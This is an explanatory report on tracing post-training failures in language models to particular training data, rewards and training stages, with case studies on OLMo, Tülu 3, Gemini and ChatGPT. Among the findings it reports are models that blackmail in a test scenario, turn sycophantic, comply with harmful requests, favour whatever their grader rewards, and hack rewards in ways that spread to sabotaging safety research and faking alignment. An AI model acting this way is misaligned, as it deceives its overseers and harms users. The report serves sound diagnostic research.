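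A tag is also weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests. Every main test question came from one of the tagged datasets, so the test measured whether the model could recognise which dataset a question came from. Mo and colleagues did not retrain without the named source to see whether the behaviour disappeared. If the shop's assistant tagged an improper refund with "support chats", the engineer would know which data to remove first, but would still have to remove it and retrain to check whether it caused the refund.

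## Removing or altering suspected data and retraining

Attribution scores give an engineer a list of suspected training examples. To find out whether those examples caused the failure, the engineer has to remove or alter them, retrain the model and measure the failure rate.

### The training runs and what they support

The engineer first retrains on the full, unaltered dataset, from the same checkpoint and with the same settings as every later run, to confirm that the failure comes back. This run is a better baseline than the deployed model, which may have gone through other training stages whose effects the engineer could mistake for effects of the data.

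The second run leaves out the suspected examples, and the third leaves out the same number of random examples as a control. The control is fairer if the random examples resemble the suspected ones in length and source, since 4,000 long support chats contain far more text than 4,000 short sums. A fourth run adds the suspected examples back, preferably to a dataset that doesn't otherwise produce the failure. In further runs, the engineer can change the data without deleting any, by rewriting the answers in the suspected examples, swapping the labels on preference pairs, or adding balancing examples that show the right behaviour in similar situations.

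| Change to the data | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the suspects | Failure falls more than after random removal | The suspects contributed, given the rest of the data |
| Remove the suspects | Failure falls no more than after random removal | The remaining data or the starting checkpoint is enough for the failure |
| Add the suspects to data that doesn't cause the failure | Failure appears | The suspects are sufficient in combination with that data |
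| Rewrite answers or swap labels | Failure falls | The new version prevents the failure |
| Add balancing examples | Failure falls | The failure is repairable without deleting the suspects |

The last two results are encouraging for repair, but they are weak evidence about the cause. Examples of the right behaviour can correct a failure even when a lack of such examples didn't cause it.

Removing suspected data from one dataset and adding it to another gives stronger evidence than doing either alone. At the furniture shop, retraining without the 4,000 support transcripts cut the rate of improper refund promises from 30% to 2%. Suppose the engineer also adds the transcripts to the training data of another shop's assistant, which never made such promises, and after retraining that assistant's rate rises to 25%. The transcripts are then close to necessary for the failure in the first dataset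 and sufficient to cause it in the second.

Testing each model on more prompts doesn't remove the random variation between training runs. If the failure rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across random seeds, the difference between one removal run and one control run has a standard error of at least 4.2 points. With three runs of each kind, it is 2.4 points. Few teams can afford many runs, so most published results depend on large effects.

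### Harmful requests with a word limit

During preference training, Ai2's open model OLMo 2 7B acquired a failure that nobody planted. Xiao and Aranguri describe it in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a study from Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools. When they asked the model to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, it refused both before and after preference training. When they added "(no more than 50 words)", it still refused before preference training but complied in 95% of attempts afterwards. They measured the failure on 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with a length or format instruction, sampling 100 answers to each.

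A study like this requires the training data and the model from before and after the suspect stage. Ai2 (2026) notes that it publishes its data, intermediate checkpoints and recipes, so outsiders can change one component and compare the result with an official checkpoint.

Ai2 had produced the 378,000 preference pairs automatically. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers, and the highest-graded answer became the preferred one. The rejected answer was picked at random from the rest. Whenever GPT-4o graded a compliant answer highest and the random pick was a refusal, the pair trained the model to comply.

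Xiao and Aranguri used a probe built from 150 separate prompts to rank the pairs by how closely each matched the model's change in behaviour. They then altered the data and repeated the preference training from the SFT checkpoint.

| Change | Pairs affected | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top-ranked pairs | 30,000 (8%) | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
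| Swap their labels | 30,000 (8%) | 78% | The same, and a small loss on school mathematics |
| Drop four source models | All pairs with an answer from any of the four | 84% | No significant loss on school mathematics |

The removal result is the best evidence about the cause. Removing the selected pairs worked better than removing the same number at random, and the test prompts weren't used to select them, so the pairs contributed to the failure. They don't account for all of it, since 37% of the harmful answers remained. The ranking method also mattered less than the main result suggests. For the smallest removals, an LLM judge and a gradient method both did better than the probe.

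Swapping labels reduced compliance more than deleting pairs did, as expected, because deleting a pair only removes its push towards compliance, while swapping its labels replaces that push with one towards refusal. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the larger effect means the dataset contains systematically mislabelled pairs. But swapping could reduce compliance even if the original labels were right, so reading the pairs gives better evidence. In all five top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied and the other refused, and most of the requests were sexually explicit or degrading. One was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which many developers would allow. In one of the lowest-ranked pairs, the preferred response refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The data was inconsistent about when to refuse, and a team has to settle its own policy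 before it can call a label wrong.

The 84% figure somewhat overstates the effect of dropping source models, because it is the best of four results. Four ranking methods each picked a different set of four source models, and the figure comes from the most effective set. Dropping source models also removes much more data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would contain an answer from at least one of the four, which is over four times as many as the 30,000 pairs. A fair control would remove that many pairs at random. Dropping source models still has a practical advantage, because it changes which models write the answers, and the team can make the same choice for its next dataset.

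Scoring the full dataset with the probe took about 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor and cost roughly $30. The gradient method took 128 hours and cost about $320, and the LLM judge cost $500. These figures exclude the work of finding the 150 prompts used by both the probe and the gradient method. To find them, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without the extra instruction, from two checkpoints, and used GPT-5-mini to score all 3.2 million answers. The judge didn't require the 150 prompts, so it may well be the least expensive choice for a single investigation.

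Other failures in preference data have been harder to remove. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) studied Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 made for OLMo 3. Training on Dolci made models more willing to answer harmful requests, especially those framed as fiction, and changes to the data or the training process prevented this. Models also learned to offer links on sensitive topics, almost all of them to invented addresses, but the changes only partly reduced this. Goodfire also could not fully stop models from learning to flatter people who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. In both of these cases, it had already found the cluster of examples involved.

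### Tracing Tülu 3's false denials with TURF

Murray and colleagues built TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) to identify possible causes of failures like those SURF finds. It looks for a feature of prompts that often accompanies the unwanted behaviour in the training data.

1. Before any investigation, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. The program sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature.
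2. When an output fails, one language model describes the response without access to the rubric. A second model, which has the rubric, picks the three descriptions most responsible for the failure.
3. For each of these, the program retrieves the 1,000 most similar response descriptions from the training data.
4. It looks up the prompts that go with those responses and counts how often each cluster of prompt features occurs.
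5. The suspected trigger is the feature of the failing prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

The first model doesn't get the rubric because a model that has it tends to write descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions", which don't match anything useful in the training data.

Tülu 3 sometimes answered with code when a prompt used elaborate vocabulary. TURF linked these answers to prompts with "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

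The counts don't account for how common a feature is overall. If 30% of all training prompts are short, "short prompt" will get about 300 hits by chance. A lower count can be stronger evidence if the feature is rare. Tülu 3 sometimes claimed that other companies' models came from Ai2, and TURF linked this to questions about who created a model, with 212 hits. Only 220 of the 940,000 training examples have prompts about the model's identity, so chance would produce less than one hit. An engineer using TURF should compare each count with the feature's share of the whole dataset.

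A count shows only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues retrained the model to test one of their findings. The CoCoNot dataset contributed about 11,000 examples that teach Tülu 3 to push back against users. Around 250 of them reject false claims in questions about inventions, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned from these examples to reject true claims in questions of the same form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it denied that he had.

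The researchers trained models with different numbers of these rejections and different numbers of balancing examples, in which the assistant accepts a true claim and answers the question. Removing rejections and adding balancing examples each made false denials rarer. The models still learned the behaviour the dataset was meant to teach, rejecting false claims over 90% of the time.

The 250 examples were only part of the cause. When the researchers also left out the rest of CoCoNot, the model's background rate of denials fell. The general lesson to push back and the specific question format evidently acted together to produce the denials.

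In a simpler case, editing the training data showed that a model had learned a habit from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than pretraining. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase occurs in 93% of the training answers to such problems, over 100,000 examples. When Murray and colleagues deleted the phrase from every answer and retrained the model, it never used the phrase. When they mixed answers with and without the phrase, how often the model used it depended on the mixture.

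These experiments repeated only SFT. Tülu 3 also went through preference training and reinforcement learning, which did not remove the habits from SFT but strengthened some and weakened others in ways the researchers could not predict. A team that repairs its SFT data should therefore repeat the later stages before relying on the new failure rate.

### When filtering did no better than chance

Rosser and Lee expected similar success with OLMo 3 and mostly didn't get it. They started from the 7-billion-parameter model as it was after mid-training and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, 1% of Ai2's SFT data for its reasoning model. They used a LoRA to save computing time. They then studied seven behaviours that distinguished the fine-tuned model from its starting point:

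- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with a probe, an LLM judge, activation methods and EK-FAC. They removed the top 10% or, in separate runs, the top 25%, and compared the results with random removal. Except for refusal, filtering by the rankings rarely beat random removal. In one case, removing examples chosen by the probe reduced mentions of ethical frameworks, but that model resembled the untuned checkpoint on every other behaviour too, so the fine-tuning itself had probably gone wrong.

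The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising. Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2%) combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 2,500 examples did not make the model say it less often. The methods did not include a plain text search, which would have guaranteed that all 50 were removed.

The researchers deleted every pair of asterisks that marks bold text from the training examples, but the share of the model's answers with bold text did not fall. This measure counted answers with any bold text, so it could have missed a reduction in how much each answer contained. The same kind of edit did reduce the use of Tülu 3's closing phrase.

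Refusal showed the pattern expected of a behaviour that depends on particular examples. Filtering reduced it, and a model fine-tuned only on coding problems did not acquire it. When the researchers added to the coding data the 25% of examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, refusal rose above the level of the model trained on the full sample without its top-ranked 10%.

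The judge and the probe had also worked on a dataset in which the bad examples were known, because reckless financial advice had been deliberately mixed with ordinary chats. Removing the examples the judge selected reduced misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero, as did removing exactly the 6,000 bad examples. Removing random examples reduced them only to 13.9%.

This test shows that the rankings and the retraining worked, so a bug is an unlikely explanation for the failures on OLMo 3. However, the test was a much easier problem. Half of the examples were bad, they all came from one source, and the researchers removed as many examples as there were bad ones. Success on this test doesn't show that the same methods would find a cause that makes up 0.2% of the data.

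### Diffuse teaching

One possible explanation is that SFT did teach these behaviours, but through so many examples that removing any 10% or 25% of them makes little difference. Each example might contribute a little, so almost any filter would leave enough of them to teach the behaviours.

If that is right, the behaviour should weaken gradually as data is removed, regardless of which examples go first. Rosser and Lee tested this for both-sides framing by removing increasing amounts of data, either in the judge's order or at random. The behaviour weakened at a similar rate in both cases, as expected if the teaching is diffuse. But removing data also gives the model less training as an assistant, which would weaken any behaviour typical of assistants.

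Another experiment fits diffuse teaching poorly. When the researchers fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, all the behaviours except refusal still appeared, though bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker. For diffuse teaching to explain this, answers to programming exercises would have to contain a faint liberal lean. That isn't impossible, since a model wrote those answers and its wording may reflect some of its habits, but a simpler explanation is that the fine-tuned model already had the behaviour before fine-tuning.

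A trait such as overconfidence can also be spread throughout each example, with no single word for a filter to delete. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026), the paper behind Goodfire's work on Dolci, planted traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence in 5% of the prompts. One remedy, removing the individual tokens that expressed the trait, was less reliable for broad traits than for narrow ones. Three other remedies, which kept the text and changed the prompt, the reward or the model's activations during training, worked more consistently.

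### Behaviour that training elicits without teaching it

Rosser and Lee favour a different explanation for most of the behaviours: the model had already learned them before SFT as part of how an assistant typically writes, and fine-tuning only made it act as an assistant more consistently. If so, almost any assistant data would bring them out.

This distinction between taught and elicited behaviour can be tested without retraining, because an elicited behaviour should appear in the earlier checkpoint once something other than fine-tuning puts it in the role of an assistant. The checkpoint often strayed from the question, and only 14.5% of its answers were usable as an assistant's. The researchers therefore tried starting its reasoning with "Okay, ", and separately compared only the usable answers. Both changes brought its behaviour closer to the fine-tuned model's. The gap closed completely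 for some behaviours, but a clear gap remained for bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal, the same three that were weaker or absent after training on coding alone.

In a second test, they took answers from Ai2's finished model, cut each one off just before the behaviour appeared, and had both the finished model and the earlier checkpoint continue it. For most behaviours, the checkpoint continued in the same way as the finished model. The exceptions were refusing requests and validating users' feelings, and the researchers conclude that SFT did teach those two.

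The evidence for elicitation is good for behaviours such as both-sides framing, where the tests agree, but mixed for bold formatting, which looked partly taught in the first test and elicited in the second. Elicitation also doesn't explain everything, because validating feelings seems to be taught and still resisted filtering. An engineer therefore can't assume that removing the most obvious examples of a taught behaviour will remove the behaviour.

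Starting from an earlier checkpoint should make SFT responsible for more of the behaviour. The researchers repeated some experiments with the model as it was before mid-training, when it almost never gave a usable answer. It needed four times as much fine-tuning to become coherent. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings at 10%, but Rosser and Lee still found the remaining behaviour surprising.

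### Copies in other datasets

This may be partly because the model learns the same things in more than one training stage. Rosser and Lee note that OLMo 3's mid-training data already contained the Tülu 3 data, which Ai2 also used to build the SFT set. Deleting an example from the SFT set doesn't undo what the model has learned from an earlier copy.

Developers reuse data so heavily that such copies are easy to overlook. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced 83 popular post-training datasets back to the datasets they were built from. Their program uses language models to read each dataset's documentation, papers and code pages, and to record which earlier datasets went into it, with the evidence and a confidence level. It rejects links in which the supposed source is newer than the dataset, sends uncertain links to a person, and then repeats the search for each source.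 Starting from the 83 datasets, this produced a network of 430 datasets connected by 971 links.

The network shows overlaps that a dataset's own description doesn't mention. For example, open-instruct-v1 includes another dataset twice by different routes, and 46.5% of its examples are redundant copies. Data can also be inherited through intermediate datasets. Caco-1.3M contains 38% of the questions in Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Its makers never added the benchmark directly, but they used two other datasets that included it. An engineer trying to remove Omni-MATH wouldn't find it in the list of sources, and the questions would stay in the data.

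Only 17 of the 83 datasets had more than 1% redundant examples, but that count includes only exact matches within a single dataset. It misses paraphrases and copies in other training stages. The network can show a shared origin even after rewriting, but only if the developers documented it.

Copies within the SFT set are a poor explanation for the OLMo 3 result, because a judge or probe gives identical examples the same score, and filtering by score would tend to delete them all. Copies in the mid-training data are a much better explanation, because the filter was never applied to them. This explanation overlaps with elicitation, since SFT would only need to elicit a behaviour that mid-training had already taught. To tell whether the behaviour came from mid-training or from a tendency that arose in pretraining, someone would have to remove the shared data from mid-training as well, which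 takes far more compute than fine-tuning a LoRA.

Before removing anything, an engineer can group the suspected data by origin. If the furniture shop's transcripts were also used to make a synthetic dataset of "difficult customers", removing only one of the two might not change the failure. Removing both tests whether their common source is responsible.

### Replacing answers where deletion fails

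Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) offers the best evidence that suspected data can still be the cause of a failure even when removing it doesn't help. The researchers had found that Gemini models with only pretraining and SFT scored much like the production models on safety tests, which they note makes SFT a promising place to intervene. But deleting SFT examples with bad properties often had surprisingly little effect, so they tried replacing the answers instead.

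Researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data. One run used answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and another used the original OLMo answers, which two other companies' models had written. The prompts were identical, so any difference came from the answers. The model trained on Gemini's answers often doubted that the year was 2026 when it summarised recent documents, and it sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both failures largely disappeared when the model was trained on the OLMo answers instead.

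The researchers then changed the answers to small groups of prompts. For date confusion, the group was the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date.

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | OLMo | Present |
| OLMo | Gemini | Absent |
| Prompts deleted | Gemini | Almost unchanged |

The same pattern held for blackmail, with 540 prompts where either answer involved role-play. An engineer who tried only deletion would have concluded that these prompts were irrelevant, but Gemini's answers to them were enough to produce each failure.

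The first row shows that Gemini's answers to the date prompts are sufficient to cause the failure when the other answers come from OLMo. The failure persists when the date prompts are removed (third row), so Gemini's answers to them aren't necessary in the ordinary sense, although Google DeepMind calls the groups both sufficient and necessary. Replacing those answers with OLMo's does prevent the failure (second row). Without the date prompts, the model seems to generalise from the rest of Gemini's answers, whereas OLMo's answers to them give it a direct example of what to do.

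Blackmail also had several redundant causes. Almost every group of Gemini answers that the researchers added to the OLMo data raised the blackmail rate, including answers to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total. However, OLMo itself almost never recognised the opportunity for blackmail, so its low rate may reflect a lack of ability. This weakens the comparison for blackmail but not the one for date confusion.

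A third behaviour, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended much less on which model wrote the answers. It declined when the researchers replaced Gemini's own prompts with OLMo's, whichever model answered them. For such a failure, rewriting answers could be as ineffective as deletion, and the engineer may need to change which situations the data covers.

### What a failed removal rules out

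With enough test prompts and training runs, a null result is good evidence that deleting the suspected set, in the dataset and training setup tested, does not reduce the failure much more than deleting random data. Deleting the set is therefore not a repair in that setup. The set may still have contributed to the failure, and removing more data or replacing the set's answers might still reduce it.

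It also may not rule out a modest effect. Rosser and Lee tested each behaviour with 100 questions. If a behaviour occurs in about half of the answers, and the answers are treated as independent, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a single comparison could easily miss a fall of 10 points.

The study's small scale further limits its conclusion. A LoRA trained on 1% of the data produced usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's finished model. A small sample also favours elicited behaviours, which almost any assistant data brings out. Behaviours that depend on a few specific examples would mostly be missing. Tülu 3, for example, learned its false denials from about 250 examples in 940,000, and a 1% sample would contain only two or three of those. The study is therefore good evidence that some broad habits resist filtering,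 but weaker evidence about how often filtering would fail in full training.

In OLMo 2, the failure that could be removed was answering requests the model should have refused, and in OLMo 3, refusal was the only behaviour that filtering reliably changed. Refusals are easy to recognise in the data, and the checkpoint before SFT rarely produced them. The false denials and the closing phrase in Tülu 3 also had a recognisable form. Filtering seems to work best when a behaviour is easy to recognise in the data and rare before SFT, though Goodfire's trouble with invented links and flattery about physics shows that finding a recognisable cluster isn't always enough.

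If removing the suspected data and retraining doesn't fix the failure, the easiest next step is to test the starting checkpoint, using a prompt or an opening phrase that makes it act as an assistant. If the checkpoint already shows the failure, filtering more of the later data is unlikely to help. If it doesn't, the engineer can plant an unrelated, harmless habit in as many examples as there were suspected ones and check whether the same procedure finds and removes it. If this control fails, the original experiment was too weak to rule out any of the suspected data. If it succeeds, the next runs should remove all suspected examples with a common origin together, then restore their prompts with corrected answers.

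## Tracing a failure to rewards and training stages

Filtering a dataset can only repair failures that the dataset caused. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so there may be no bad example to delete. The engineer then has to examine the rewards, the tasks and the order of the training stages.

### Causes that no example contains

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case from a boat racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the trained agent steered in circles to hit the same few targets instead of finishing the race.

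A reward can cause trouble with a much smaller flaw. Developers often subtract a penalty, with strength β, that keeps the model close to its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for where such training ends if it reaches its optimum:

P_new(*y*) ∝ P_old(*y*) × exp(R(*y*)/β),

where R(*y*) is the reward for answer *y*. If answers with some verbal tic score *b* higher than otherwise equal answers, training multiplies the odds of the tic by exp(*b*/β). With *b* = 0.1 and β = 0.02, that is a factor of 148, which would take a tic from 1 in 1,000 answers to about 13%. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, but a preference too small to notice in any single score can still produce an obvious habit.

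The training environment, meaning the tasks and the software that checks the answers, can also cause failures. Rewarding a coding model for passing tests makes sense only if the tests are correct and the program can't quit before they run. Developers also combine several rewards, so giving more weight to one reduces the relative influence of the others.

The order of stages is harder to study because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained the same models along five paths, using survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly give different answers. All the paths began with SFT. Some continued with DPO, some with GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that compares the scores of several answers to one prompt), and some with both, in either order.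 In the main experiments, only the last stage used data that favoured one group.

On questions that the training covered, the models usually ended up more one-sided than the data. This effect was weakest when GRPO came last, after DPO, and stronger when DPO came last. The researchers conclude that the order matters, but swapping the order also changed which method received the one-sided data. The two paths that ended in GRPO make a better comparison, because both received the one-sided data during GRPO. Of these, the models first trained with DPO on balanced data exaggerated the one-sidedness less. This may be because DPO makes a model so sure of its answers that its samples during GRPO are nearly all alike. Similar answers tend to get equal scores, and the model learns nothing from a group of answers with equal scores.

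### Comparing checkpoints

The first step is to measure the failure rate at each saved checkpoint, using the same prompts, sampling settings and judge, and plot it against training time. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant invents delivery dates in 2% of chats after SFT and 3% after preference training, and the rate then climbs to 31% during reinforcement learning. The engineer can concentrate on reinforcement learning, but the curve doesn't show whether the increase came from a particular reward, the tasks, or more training of any kind.

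*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model does whatever it believes its grader rewards. The researchers used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on made-up articles in which graders reward one coding style and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on articles with these preferences swapped. The grader gap is the difference between the two copies in how often they used the first style.

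The gap trended upwards over the run. It stayed small when the articles set two authorities other than the grader against each other, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone. These results are good evidence that the tendency grew during reinforcement learning, but nobody repeated the run with different rewards, so they don't identify the reward or task responsible. Separately, the researchers compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks. The average gap for one coding style was 33 points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

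Later stages can strengthen or weaken a failure, as they did with the habits Tülu 3 learned in SFT, so the engineer should measure the failure in the checkpoint from every stage. Whether a later stage can undo the effects of an earlier one depends on the training method. When Liu and colleagues trained politically one-sided models further on balanced data, SFT could restore an even split, but DPO barely changed the models.

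A fall in the curve can also mislead. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which causes emergent misalignment, and then on harmless chats. Even after 10,000 harmless chats, models that looked fine on the standard questions could still give harmful answers to prompts with code-related cues. Some test prompts at each checkpoint should therefore resemble the training data from earlier stages.

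### Auditing the reward

The second step is to check whether the reward prefers the failure. The engineer takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without, and scores both with each reward signal used in training. For prompt *x*, the uplift is

*d* = R(*x*, answer with the behaviour) − R(*x*, answer without it).

If *d* is positive on average, training on that reward pushes towards the behaviour. This check requires no training, only the reward signals and a few hundred pairs.

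Pairs drawn from training logs may differ in many other ways. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably also more playful than one that doesn't, and the reward might favour the playfulness. Rewriting one answer to make a minimal pair avoids this problem. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used 50 scored pairs to identify six likely biases in a reward model, then had GPT-4o minimally edit rejected answers to add one bias at a time without changing the substance. It used the edited pairs to retrain reward models, but such pairs are equally suitable for an audit. Replacing one harmless metaphor with another would serve as a control.

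An audit measures how the reward scores a fixed set of answers, but training moves the model towards new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set can distinguish a successful correction of a reward from one that only shifts the problem to another bias, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to tell the difference.

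### Rerunning without the suspected signal

The third step is to repeat the training without the suspected reward, starting from the checkpoint just before the failure rate began to rise. Removing any reward gives the others more relative influence, so a control run should remove a different reward of similar weight. The engineer should also check that the model still learns what the suspected reward was meant to teach, because a model that learns very little will have fewer failures of most kinds.

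Lamparth and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, using four random seeds for each. The penalty was subtracted for every token to stop the model from being wordy. It made the answers shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer factual questions right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the change.

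An audit of the penalty alone would probably have missed this effect, which arose from combining the penalty with the main reward. The penalty depends only on the number of tokens, so two answers of equal length get the same deduction however confident they sound.

### OpenAI's goblins

In late 2025, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was putting more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) is the company's account of tracing the habit to a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The rise didn't look alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger one. A new analysis found that the mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could select, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

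Those two figures put Nerdy's rate of mentions per response at 0.667/0.025, or 26.7, times the overall rate. The rate for all other responses is 0.333/0.975, or 0.342, times the overall rate. Nerdy's rate is therefore about 78 times the rate for all other responses.

Chance can't plausibly explain a ratio that large, but other things could. Nerdy's system prompt included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which might lead the model to mention goblins without any special training. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

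OpenAI next audited the rewards. It compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that fits is 21, with higher scores in 16. If the reward were equally likely to score either kind of output higher and the datasets were independent, 16 or more out of 21 would happen about 1 time in 75. The result is less striking if OpenAI checked many rewards and picked the one that stood out. The audit also used unedited outputs, so it can't show whether the reward favored goblins or whimsy in general. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same outputs and scoring them again would have separated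 the two.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt during training. It takes this as evidence that the style spread from Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour, which is plausible because all the training acts on the same weights. But something else, such as another reward, could also have produced the parallel rise by encouraging mentions of creatures in both conditions.

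OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then use some of the model's outputs as SFT data, which strengthens the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation showed that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

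OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the personality but still mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4, so by then the habit didn't require the personality prompt. The rise is consistent with the feedback loop, although GPT-5.5 also differs from GPT-5.4 in many other ways.

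| Link in the explanation | OpenAI's evidence | Tested by removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy chats produced most of the goblins | Rate ratio of 78, then a drop when the personality was retired | Yes |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Scores of outputs for the same tasks | No, but measured directly |
| That reward taught the model the habit | Mentions rose during training | No |
| The habit spread to chats without the prompt | Parallel rise in both conditions | No |
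| Reused outputs passed it on to GPT-5.5 | Creature words in the SFT data, further rise | No |

The drop in March confirms that most of the goblins were in Nerdy responses, but it doesn't show how the model learned to produce them. Removing Nerdy responses from the traffic would lower the overall rate by about 66%, to 0.342 of its previous level, whether or not the reward had taught the habit.

OpenAI has since removed the reward from training and filtered out data containing creature words. It reports no result for either change, and because it made both, a decline in creature mentions in later models wouldn't show which one worked. Four training runs would separate the effects, one for each combination of keeping or removing the reward and keeping or filtering the creature data. The engineer would count mentions in each model with and without the Nerdy prompt. If removing the reward also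 stopped the rise without the prompt, that would confirm that the reward's effect had spread beyond the prompt.

OpenAI's explanation is probably right in outline, since the audit found a reward that favored the habit in the part of the product where the habit was strongest. That may be enough evidence to act on for a harmless habit. A team investigating a dangerous failure with the same evidence would still have three links in the explanation to test.

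### GPT-4o and changes that looked harmless alone

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 was harder to trace because OpenAI had introduced several changes at once. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said without qualification that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its longer post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI was more cautious, giving an "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part". It believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that a new reward based on users' ratings had probably added to the sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

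For example, suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and two new signals each score it 0.6 points above. With only one new signal added, the honest answer still scores 0.4 points higher, but with both added, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. Each new signal would pass if tested alone, and an audit of the primary reward would find nothing wrong. To find this kind of failure, the engineer has to audit the weighted total that training uses.

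OpenAI's trials with users couldn't easily reveal the problem either. The trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in the new reward. If users tend to rate agreeable answers highly, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that counts those ratings.

The company added instructions to the system prompt late on a Sunday and began restoring the previous model the next day. Restoring the old model undoes every change in the update at once, so it can show that the update caused the failure but not which change did. This evidence fits the hedged wording of the second post much better than the confident wording of the first.

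### Reward hacking with and without permission

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to hack coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. When a system prompt during training presented hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but didn't develop the wider misalignment. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

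Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on an open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that the model had to hack them to pass. One of their inoculation prompts included the statement "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". For comparison, they trained models in a version of the environment with the loopholes closed. They then tested all the models on unrelated scenarios, such as one where an AI trading assistant could frame a colleague, and averaged ten measures into a misalignment score.

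| Training | Learned to hack? | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes closed | No | Low |
| Loopholes open | Yes, in about 100% of attempts | 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs |
| Loopholes open, with inoculation prompt | Yes | Close to models that never hacked |
| Articles approving of hacking first, then loopholes open | Yes, in about 100% of attempts | 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs |

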